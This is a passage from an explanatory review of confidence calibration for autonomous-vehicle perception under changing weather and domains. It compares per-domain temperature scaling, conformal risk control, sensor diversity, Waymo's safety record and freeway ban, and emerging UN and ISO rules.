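Their method first fits a temperature to each calibration domain. It then labels every image with its domain's temperature and fits a linear formula that predicts this label from the image's features. The formula predicts a temperature for each new image, so the car would not need to know which domain it was in. The formula should be more stable than Gong and colleagues' regression because it is fitted to thousands of individual images rather than eight or nine group averages.

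The table gives the average ECE in domains that Yu and colleagues did not use for calibration.

| Images | Network | No correction | One temperature | Temperature per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged photographs (ImageNet-C) | ResNet-50 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Damaged photographs (ImageNet-C) | ViT-Base | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Cells under a microscope (RxRx1) | ResNeXt-50 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.051 |
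| Landmarks (GLDv2) | ResNet-50 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

The ImageNet-C result is weaker evidence about new conditions than it appears, because the calibration domains had the lightest and heaviest image damage and the targets had the three levels in between. Similarly, a car's classifier has an easier task in moderate fog if it has labelled data from light and dense fog than if it has no data from fog.

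The microscope images are a better test because each domain is a separate laboratory experiment with its own real differences. Four experiments were used for calibration and 14 as targets, and the ECE fell by more than half compared with using one temperature. The gain on the landmarks was small even with 30 calibration domains, so the number of domains does not predict the benefit.

Yu and colleagues also used confidence to estimate accuracy without labels. If a classifier is calibrated in a new domain, its average confidence there equals its accuracy. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, the estimate was off by an average of 1.7 percentage points with a temperature per image, compared with 4.0 points with one temperature for all images. A fleet operator could use such an estimate to notice that its classifiers had become less accurate in a new place. On the microscope images, the estimate was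 still off by about 5 points on average.

They also prove a bound on the error in a new domain, which has the form

error in target ≤ average error in calibration domains + ½ × distance + λ + sampling error

Here "error" is the average difference between the fitted correction and the best one for the domain. The distance measures how far the target's images are from the closest mixture of calibration domains, and λ is large if no single correction suits both that mixture and the target. Calibrating each domain well reduces the first term but not the distance, which could be the largest term when a car first drives in a blizzard.

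### Calibration in every domain and misleading features

A classifier calibrated in each of several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them, such as a drive with rain and fog in any proportion. Calibrating on pooled data ensures calibration only for the proportions in the pool.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, argue that calibration in every domain can also show that a classifier ignores misleading features. In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.90 probability of illness. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on something that differs between hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

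A simplified version of their model explains the connection. Suppose that pedestrians and other objects are equally common, and that a classifier's score is the sum of two independent features that follow bell curves. Let m be the difference between the average scores of pedestrians and of other objects, and v the variance of the score within each group. If zero lies midway between the two averages, Bayes' theorem gives

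log-odds of "pedestrian" = (m / v) × score

A classifier that converts scores to probabilities the same way in every domain can be calibrated in all of them only if m / v is the same in each.

Suppose a person's outline adds 1 to both m and v in every city. A bright background also adds 1 to v in every city, but it adds 1 to m in city A and 0 in city B. The ratio m/v is then 2/2 = 1 in A and 1/2 in B, so a score of 2 means a probability of 0.88 in A and 0.73 in B. If the classifier ignored the background, the ratio would be 1 in both cities.

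Two domains can agree by coincidence. In a third city where the background adds 2 to both m and v, the ratio is 3/3, the same as in A, so comparing those two cities would not reveal the fault. The theorem therefore requires more than 2 × d domains, where d is the number of misleading features. Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier of this kind that is calibrated in that many domains gives the misleading features no weight. It is then calibrated in every other domain of the same family, even those where the misleading features point the opposite way. The proof excludes only sets of domains that line up in an exceptional way.

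One misleading feature therefore requires at least 3 domains, 10 require 21, and 100 require 201. Few developers have labelled data from 201 driving conditions. The theorem also assumes that the other features stay equally informative everywhere. Fog breaks this assumption by making a person's outline less informative. If the outline adds only 0.5 to m in fog, the ratio changes even for a classifier that uses no misleading feature.

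Wald and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only linear models with unlimited data, and they treat it as motivation for their experiments. In the experiments, they added a penalty for miscalibration in each training domain. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 44.2% on satellite images from the worst unseen region, and from 66.7% to 75.8% on tissue images from an unseen hospital. Because these results measure accuracy, they support the claim about misleading features but do not show how well calibrated the classifiers were in the new places.

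A smaller study, *Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE and Naive Calibration* (Liu, 2022), tested the simplest version of the idea, which fits one isotonic regression to pooled data. Liu generated 200 artificial datasets, each with four misleading features and four training domains, although the theorem would require at least nine domains. Accuracy in new domains rose for four of the seven types of classifier, by at most about 3 percentage points, and did not change significantly for the other three.

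### Whether to train on the extra domains instead

A developer with labelled images from three domains could train the classifier on all three instead of reserving two for calibration. Gong and colleagues tried this on Office-Home.

| Use of the three domains | Measure | Clip art | Art | Product | Real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for training, two for calibration | Accuracy | 38% | 46% | 60% | 62% | 52% |
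| All three for training | Accuracy | 45% | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% |
| One for training, two for calibration (ensemble) | ECE | 0.113 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| All three for training | ECE | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.070 |

Training on all the domains gave almost the same average ECE as holding some back for calibration, and about 12 more correct answers per 100 images. This is a serious objection to holding back whole domains, since a car needs correct answers as well as calibrated confidence. However, calibration domains gave the lower ECE on clip art and art, which Gong and colleagues describe as the styles least like the classifier's training data. This matters because a car most needs calibrated confidence in unfamiliar conditions.

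One compromise is to train on all the domains and fit the correction on other images from the same domains. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, tested several methods this way on four collections of images, using three domains for training and fitting and a fourth as the target. The figures are average ECEs.

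| Correction | PACS | Office-Home | Digits-DG | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.126 | 0.169 |
| One shared temperature | 0.091 | 0.098 | 0.111 | 0.140 |
| Gong and colleagues, nearest cluster | 0.088 | 0.098 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Yu and colleagues, temperature per image | 0.095 | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.131 |
| One temperature, with noise added to the calibration images | 0.092 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.151 |
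| Consistency-guided scaling | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.129 |
| Temperature fitted with target labels | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.087 |

The methods of Gong and Yu hardly improved on one shared temperature, probably because the classifier had already trained on every calibration domain. Its errors on those domains indicate how confident it should be in familiar styles, but not in unfamiliar ones, and clustering the familiar images doesn't change that. The good results in Gong and colleagues' own tests therefore seem to depend on calibration domains that the classifier was not trained on. Keeping those domains out of training lowers accuracy. When Choi and colleagues switched to such an arrangement on PACS, with one domain for training and two for calibration, accuracy fell from 78% to 50%.

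### Imitating an unfamiliar style

Choi and colleagues' method, consistency-guided scaling, is designed to avoid this drawback by making familiar images look unfamiliar. An early layer of an image network produces many maps, each showing where a simple pattern, such as an edge, occurs. The method treats the average and spread of each map as the image's style, and what remains after removing them as its content.

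The method takes two calibration images of the same class and gives the first one the style of the second, then the content of the second. Each exchange produces a new set of probabilities. The temperature is the value that minimises

negative log-likelihood + λ₁ × style difference + λ₂ × content difference

The two differences measure how much the probabilities change when the style or the content changes, and λ₁ and λ₂ are their weights. If a new style often changes the answer, high confidence in the original answer increases the total, so the method tends to set a higher temperature.

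Choi and colleagues altered the style or content of target images and found that the images whose predictions varied most also had the most overconfident predictions. The method builds on this observation. On PACS, which has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, it came close to the calibration achievable with target labels. On VLCS it did only slightly better than Yu and colleagues' method, and the margins of error overlap.

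It also failed on easy targets. When the target was photographs in PACS, the ECE rose from 0.013 without correction to 0.086 with the method. On Caltech, one of the collections in VLCS, it rose from 0.023 to 0.113. Adding noise to the calibration images gave even higher ECEs, 0.157 and 0.183. These methods adjust confidence for a difficult target, as Gong and colleagues' shared temperature did with clip art and art, and all of them can leave the classifier underconfident when the target is easy.

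Exchanging styles might imitate light fog fairly well, because haze lowers contrast, but it could not imitate fog dense enough to hide a pedestrian.

### Later methods and tests closer to driving

Some newer methods also avoid using a single temperature, but they need unlabelled target images. *DA-Cal* (2026), which covers labelling every pixel of an image, calls one temperature for all images unrealistic when the source and target differ a lot. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adjusts the temperature of a large pretrained model during use so that its probabilities on the new images agree with those of a second model. A fleet could do this during its first storm as the images arrived. But the adjustment would not detect overconfidence that both models shared.

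The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* lists as an open question whether agreement between models, or between altered versions of an image, can substitute for calibration when target labels are missing. The results on PACS suggest that it sometimes can, but those on photographs and Caltech suggest that it is unreliable.

The comparisons above use drawings, photographs, digits, cells, tissue and satellite images, but no road scenes in real fog or recordings from a new lidar. The closest evidence from driving is Query2Uncertainty, which also varies the correction from one object to the next, but it learns from a single dataset and gave mixed results in artificial fog and snow. Researchers could run a direct test with existing data by training a classifier on clear days, calibrating it on the rain, fog and night images in ACDC, and testing it on snow. Repeating this with each of the four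 conditions held out in turn would show whether the condition at the end of the range is again the hardest.

### EUA-Cal, a rival that needs no extra domains

Xie and colleagues try to prevent overconfidence during training, so their method, EUA-Cal, needs neither calibration domains nor target images. It builds on their finding that networks are best calibrated early in training. The method has three steps:

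1. Train the network for a while and save a copy at the point where it is both fairly accurate and well calibrated. For ResNet-50 on the CIFAR photographs, this was after 60 of 200 rounds.
2. Use the saved copy to compute two sets of probabilities for each training image. One set is the copy's own predictions. The other depends on how similar the image's features are to the average features of each class.
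3. Train the network with a penalty for moving away from either set.

The network therefore stays moderately confident about images that the early copy classified ambiguously, even after learning their labels. On CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 0.092 to 0.013 and accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.7%. With a copy saved late in training, the ECE was 0.062, so most of the gain comes from using an early copy. However, the main comparison does not include temperature scaling, a much simpler method that Guo and colleagues had used to reach an ECE of 0.013 on another network.

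The more relevant results are for new data. Xie and colleagues trained the language model Llama3-8B on easy science questions and tested it on other datasets.

| Test questions | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science, as in training | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| Hard science | 0.183 | 0.093 |
| Science from another collection | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| Common sense | 0.254 | 0.125 |

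EUA-Cal roughly halved the error on the hard science and common sense questions, but the error was still more than five times that on familiar questions. On small photographs with artificial damage, it had a lower ECE than most of the methods it was compared with at every level of severity. Xie and colleagues mention driving in bad weather as a motivation but did not test it.

No study directly compares EUA-Cal with the methods that use several domains. The nearest-cluster method removed 62% of the uncorrected error on DomainNet, and Gong and colleagues' ensemble removed 25% on Office-Home, but these tasks differ too much from Xie and colleagues' to rank the approaches. EUA-Cal lets a developer use every labelled domain for training, which avoids the loss of accuracy described above, but it requires retraining the network, which temperature scaling does not. Because the two approaches act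 at different stages, a developer could train with EUA-Cal and then fit temperatures on any domains left over, though neither paper tests this combination.

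## What calibrated confidence cannot do and what else protects a vehicle

Even with a calibration correction that worked in every kind of weather, a car could still have a detector that misses half the pedestrians, or a classifier that gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

### Ranking quality

A classifier that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer is calibrated, but the car cannot use that confidence to tell which answers are doubtful. Ranking quality, usually called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

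Suppose three classifiers label the same 100 images and each gets 80 right. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, so by Chow's rule a classifier should answer only when its confidence is above 0.90.

| Classifier | Confidence | Accuracy at that confidence | ECE | Ranking quality | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 for all images | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 10 |
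| B | 0.98 for half, 0.62 for half | 0.98 and 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 6 |
| C | 0.999 for half, 0.95 for half | 0.98 and 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 20 |

A declines all 100 images. B answers the 50 images where its confidence is high, gets one wrong and declines the rest. C ranks the images in the same order as B, but its confidence is always above 0.90, so it answers all 100 and makes 20 mistakes.

C has the highest loss but is easy to repair. Isotonic regression fitted on labelled images from the same condition would replace 0.999 with 0.98 and 0.95 with 0.62, turning C into B. No adjustment of A's confidence can turn A into B, because A gives every image the same confidence.

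The Brier score reflects both faults. Applied to whether each answer is right, it splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − separation + a × (1 − a)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Separation is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy a. The last part is 0.16 for all three classifiers. A scores 0.16, B scores 0.16 − 0.0324 = 0.1276, and C scores 0.0546 − 0.0324 + 0.16 = 0.1822. Recalibration can reduce miscalibration to zero, but increasing separation requires a better classifier or more information.

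Dense fog can leave a classifier unable to tell pedestrians from everything else. Of the 400 identical grey smudges in the earlier example, 80 are pedestrians, so a car that treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm brakes for all 400. If each needless stop counts as one unit of harm, braking every time causes 320 units, while driving on every time would cause 1,520. Calibration leads the car to the less harmful action, but only a sensor that can distinguish the smudges would avoid the needless stops.

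### Errors in one class

A classifier can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for one class, just as it can be for one kind of weather. Suppose a classifier labels 950 vehicles and 50 pedestrians, always with a confidence of 0.90. It is right about 874 of the vehicles (92%) and 26 of the pedestrians (52%). Overall, it is right 900 times out of 1,000, so the ECE is zero, although the classifier is overconfident by 0.38 about pedestrians.

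Beemelmanns and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a separate correction for each class. But combining three classes with four kinds of weather, day and night, and three ranges of distance would make 72 groups. Even with 100 labelled objects in each, a group's measured accuracy would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and finding enough objects is hardest for the rarest groups, such as trucks at night.

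### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another safeguard is a program that detects images unlike the training data. It computes an unfamiliarity score, for example from how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The car can then slow down or request help, whatever the classifier's confidence.

Developers can set the threshold so that only 1% of familiar images trigger an alarm. They cannot know what share of unfamiliar images will trigger one, because they have no sample of conditions that nobody has recorded. Testing on artificial snow shows how well the program recognises artificial snow, but not necessarily how well it recognises other unfamiliar conditions.

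False alarms are also a problem when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the program catches 95% of those but also flags about 1% of familiar frames. At 10 frames a second, it raises about 3 correct alarms an hour and 360 false ones. A blizzard affects thousands of consecutive frames, so the program can reduce false alarms by waiting for a sustained rise in the score. Waiting works less well for a strange object that appears for one second, because it affects only 10 frames.

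The method also assumes that unfamiliar images are the ones the classifier gets wrong. Light fog can make an image look unfamiliar with little effect on accuracy, while dense fog can make a pedestrian look like the distant smudges seen on a clear day. Beemelmanns and colleagues' results are consistent with this problem, since their measure of familiarity improved the lidar's calibration when the sensors were misaligned but worsened it in snow and fog. An alarm is therefore a good reason for caution, but its absence is weak evidence that the classifier is right.

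### Sensors that fail differently

A second sensor adds information, which recalibration cannot do. How much it helps depends on whether the two sensors fail at the same time. For example, a camera and a radar might each miss 5% of pedestrians in ordinary weather, but wet snow sometimes covers both.

| Condition | Share of pedestrians | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
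| Ordinary weather | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Wet snow on both sensors | 10% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 3.8% |

An engineer who knew only the averages and assumed independence would multiply 10.5% by 10.5% and expect both sensors to miss the same pedestrian 1.1% of the time. The actual figure is about three and a half times as high, even though the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather. If the developer replaced the radar with a sensor that misses 10.5% of pedestrians in all weather, the joint figure would drop to 1.1%. The new sensor is no better on average, but snow does not affect it.

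Waymo relies heavily on such variety. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* lists 5 lidars, 6 radars and 29 cameras on its fifth-generation system. The article also reports Elon Musk's objection, made in August 2025, that mixing sensors creates "sensor contention", which adds risk and keeps Waymo's cars off highways. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways three months later. Disagreement between different kinds of sensors is difficult for the software that combines them, but it is also evidence that one of them may be wrong, and a car with only cameras gets no such warning.

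Sensors that work without daylight do not guarantee safe driving at night. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, in which a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark. This difference alone does not show whether the cars drive less safely at night or simply drive more of their miles then.

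### How conformal risk control sets a threshold

Conformal risk control directly limits missed objects. The developer chooses α, the largest average share of objects the detector may miss, and the method finds a confidence threshold that keeps the average within that limit. It does not need calibrated scores.

The developer runs the detector on n labelled images. For any threshold τ, let R(τ) be the share of objects in an image that have no matching box with a score of at least τ, averaged over the n images. The method picks the highest τ for which

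(n × R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The left side is the average miss rate over the n labelled images and one imaginary image in which the detector misses everything. The imaginary image stands in for the next image the car will see, whose miss rate is unknown. If that next image comes from the same conditions as the labelled ones, so that it could equally well have been any of the n + 1, its expected miss rate is at most α.

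The method requires a stricter threshold when there are fewer labelled images. With a budget of 20% and 128 labelled images, the detector may miss an average of up to 19.4% of the objects in each of those images. With 9 images the limit is 11.1%, and with fewer than 4 no threshold qualifies.

The budget applies to an average, so it can hide the same kinds of error as the ECE. If every image contains 9 vehicles and 1 pedestrian, a detector can miss 13% of the vehicles and 80% of the pedestrians and still stay within the 20% budget. It can also stay within the budget if it finds every object in eight images and none in the next two.

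The guarantee includes objects the detector misses, which many related methods leave out. According to Taylor and colleagues, the one earlier conformal method they found for bad driving conditions gives each detected road user a set of possible classes, but its guarantee does not cover pedestrians the detector misses.

### Conformal thresholds in fog and at night

Taylor and colleagues tested conformal risk control with an unmodified YOLOv8x detector and a miss budget of 20%. They used BDD100K and 889 DAWN photographs of fog, rain, sand and snow. For each kind of weather in DAWN, they repeatedly split the photographs in half at random, set the threshold on one half and counted misses on the other.

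| Test | How they set the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | One threshold for all weather | 25.1% | |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | Separate threshold for each | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Threshold from clear days | 28% to 36% | |
| BDD100K, night | Separate threshold for each night condition | Within 20% | 43 to 117 |

The shared threshold exceeded the budget in fog in 98% of 200 random splits, so the failure cannot be explained by one unlucky split. Separate thresholds stayed within the budget in every kind of weather in DAWN, with a moderate increase in false alarms.

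At night, meeting the 20% guarantee meant accepting 117 false alarms per image. In the BDD100K images that Taylor and colleagues used for training, the detector drew about 153 boxes per image with a score of at least 0.001. If it draws a similar number at night, meeting the guarantee means keeping most of them. A planner could not brake for all these boxes. It could discard those that vanish in the next frame or that the lidar data contradict, but each such filter would also remove some real objects, and the 20% guarantee would no longer apply to the remaining boxes.

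Changing the threshold may not be enough to meet a lower miss budget. Depending on the condition, the detector produced no matching box for 11% to 18% of objects, even counting boxes with scores as low as 0.001. No threshold can recover these objects, so a miss budget of 10% would require a better detector or another sensor.

Separate thresholds also did little to reduce the weighted sum of errors. Taylor and colleagues compared them with a single threshold that minimises false alarms plus λ times the misses, where λ is again the number of false alarms considered as bad as one miss. With separate thresholds, this sum was between 0.98 and 1.03 times as high. The two results are compatible. At night, real objects often score as low as false boxes do, so finding each additional object brings many false alarms. A fixed miss budget requires the car to accept them, while a fixed λ lets it stop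 lowering the threshold once each additional object brings more than λ false alarms.

Taylor and colleagues therefore prefer λ as the main setting. They plan to add the miss budget as a floor, so the car would use whichever of the two is more cautious. This combination is still untested.

The guarantee holds only if the labelled images come from the same weather as the next image and the car knows which weather it is in. Identifying the weather proved difficult, since the programs that Taylor and colleagues built to recognise it from the camera alone did not isolate fog. A car that cannot identify the weather could use its lowest threshold in all weather. Lowering a threshold never adds misses, so the car would stay within the budget in every kind of weather on the list, but the false alarms that occur at night would then also occur on clear days.

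There are no labelled images of a first blizzard, so the guarantee does not apply. Some versions of the method loosen the limit to allow for a difference between old and new conditions, but Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows in practice how much to loosen it. Gong and colleagues designed their method, which uses several source domains, for this case, but it gives an informed guess with no comparable guarantee.

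### Limits on where and when a car drives

A company can also keep its cars out of conditions they handle badly. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, which may be limited to certain roads, speeds, times of day and kinds of weather.

In November 2026 California narrowed this domain for Waymo. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three driverless cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The pause affected 5 of Waymo's 13 areas, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses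 all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

It was the second such pause that year. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Freeway rides gradually resumed from late July. The DMV found that cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes. It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

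No public account gives the cars' confidence or establishes whether they failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and planned badly, so the case is evidence about operating limits rather than calibration. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because the car can read its position from a map. A ban on construction zones is much harder to enforce because a zone can appear overnight and the car may have to recognise it on the spot, which is the task that may have failed here. Waymo and the DMV used the freeway ban because the narrower limit had not worked, but it also ruled out every freeway trip that would have been safe.

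Like construction zones, fog and snow can catch a car in the middle of a trip. A company can use forecasts to keep its fleet parked on a snowy day, but a fog bank may cover only one valley. CBS News reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were driving into flooded streets. By the time the company knew about the problem and could stop the whole fleet, some cars were already in the water. A car that meets such a condition during a trip needs a way to recognise it, either from its own sensors, as with Tesla's visibility warnings, or from a company message.

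### Whether only the crash record counts

Calibration is only a means to safety, so a passenger might reasonably argue that if the cars rarely crash, their calibration doesn't matter. A car with a poor ECE may be safer than a well-calibrated one whose planner is reckless, provided its own planner is cautious. The crash record measures the whole system, including the remote staff who help the cars.

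Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. That is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 95% lower for crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 93% lower for crashes that injured pedestrians.

An outside analysis by IIHS of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 supports the general result. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers and an injury crash rate 81% lower. Jacobs writes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the comparison is not perfectly even.

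This record is good evidence that the cars reduce injuries on the city streets where they drive, but much weaker evidence about rare conditions. Suppose they drove 1 mile in 1,000, or about 271,000 miles, in dense fog. If they had crashed there at ten times the human rate, fog would account for about 10 of their roughly 182 injury crashes. Without those 10, the overall reduction would be 83% instead of 82%.

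Driving 271,000 miles in fog without an injury crash would not show that the cars' injury-crash rate there is below the human average either. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 11 per million miles, about three times the human average of 3.77, though people presumably also crash more in fog. The cars would need about 800,000 miles in fog without an injury crash to show that their rate was below that average. By comparison, about 250 independently sampled objects to which a detector assigns the same confidence are enough to estimate its accuracy at that confidence to within 5 percentage points. A calibration test is much less complete than a crash record, but a developer can run it before anyone is hurt.

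Waymo states some of these limits. Its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither the Waymo nor the human figures cover snow. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the comparison does not adjust for time of day. The reduction also varies by crash type, from 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections to 48% fewer in rear-end crashes.

Waymo's injury figures can also miss hazards. Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in those figures, yet the regulator judged the cars an imminent hazard. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software also keeps changing, so many of the recorded miles belong to earlier versions. A new sensor would make the old record even less relevant.

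Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results, to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release. It does not base that decision on the crash comparison, but it uses the crash record afterwards to check the safety case.

### What rules and standards require

International rules now take the same approach. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, describes a framework centred on the safety case rather than on a single performance figure that every vehicle must meet.

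In minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting gives a similar explanation. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict tests with pass marks. One of the two texts is now UN Regulation 185. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its operational design domain.

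The manufacturer therefore has to argue that its classifier is well calibrated. There is no pass mark for ECE, but a manufacturer that claims its car slows down when the classifier has low confidence about an object would need evidence that those confidence values are reliable. If the car's operating domain includes fog, evidence from clear days would not support the claim. An assessor who accepted a single ECE averaged over all weather could miss calibration errors that occur in fog.

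Late amendments dealt with limits more explicitly. The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to identify the limitations of each simulation tool and describe how the driving system responds to failures, for example with a fallback, redundant equipment or different kinds of systems. These requirements suit a broken sensor better than an overconfident classifier, which produces no fault signal.

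Two industry standards address that second kind of problem. ISO 21448, published in 2022 and titled "Safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough. A camera that cannot detect a pedestrian through fog is one example. The Tempe crash is another, since Uber's software reported no sensor failures. Developers following the standard look for conditions that trigger such hazards, test the known conditions, and argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

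ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar reasoning to the AI components of road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for each component, justify the data used for training and testing, and keep monitoring performance after release. It is a "publicly available specification", which is quicker to publish than a full standard and more provisional. As with ISO 21448, developers set the numerical targets themselves, so two manufacturers could both follow it and tolerate very different amounts of overconfidence in snow.

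A UN working group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles, which may include more specific guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists the document for submission in June 2027.
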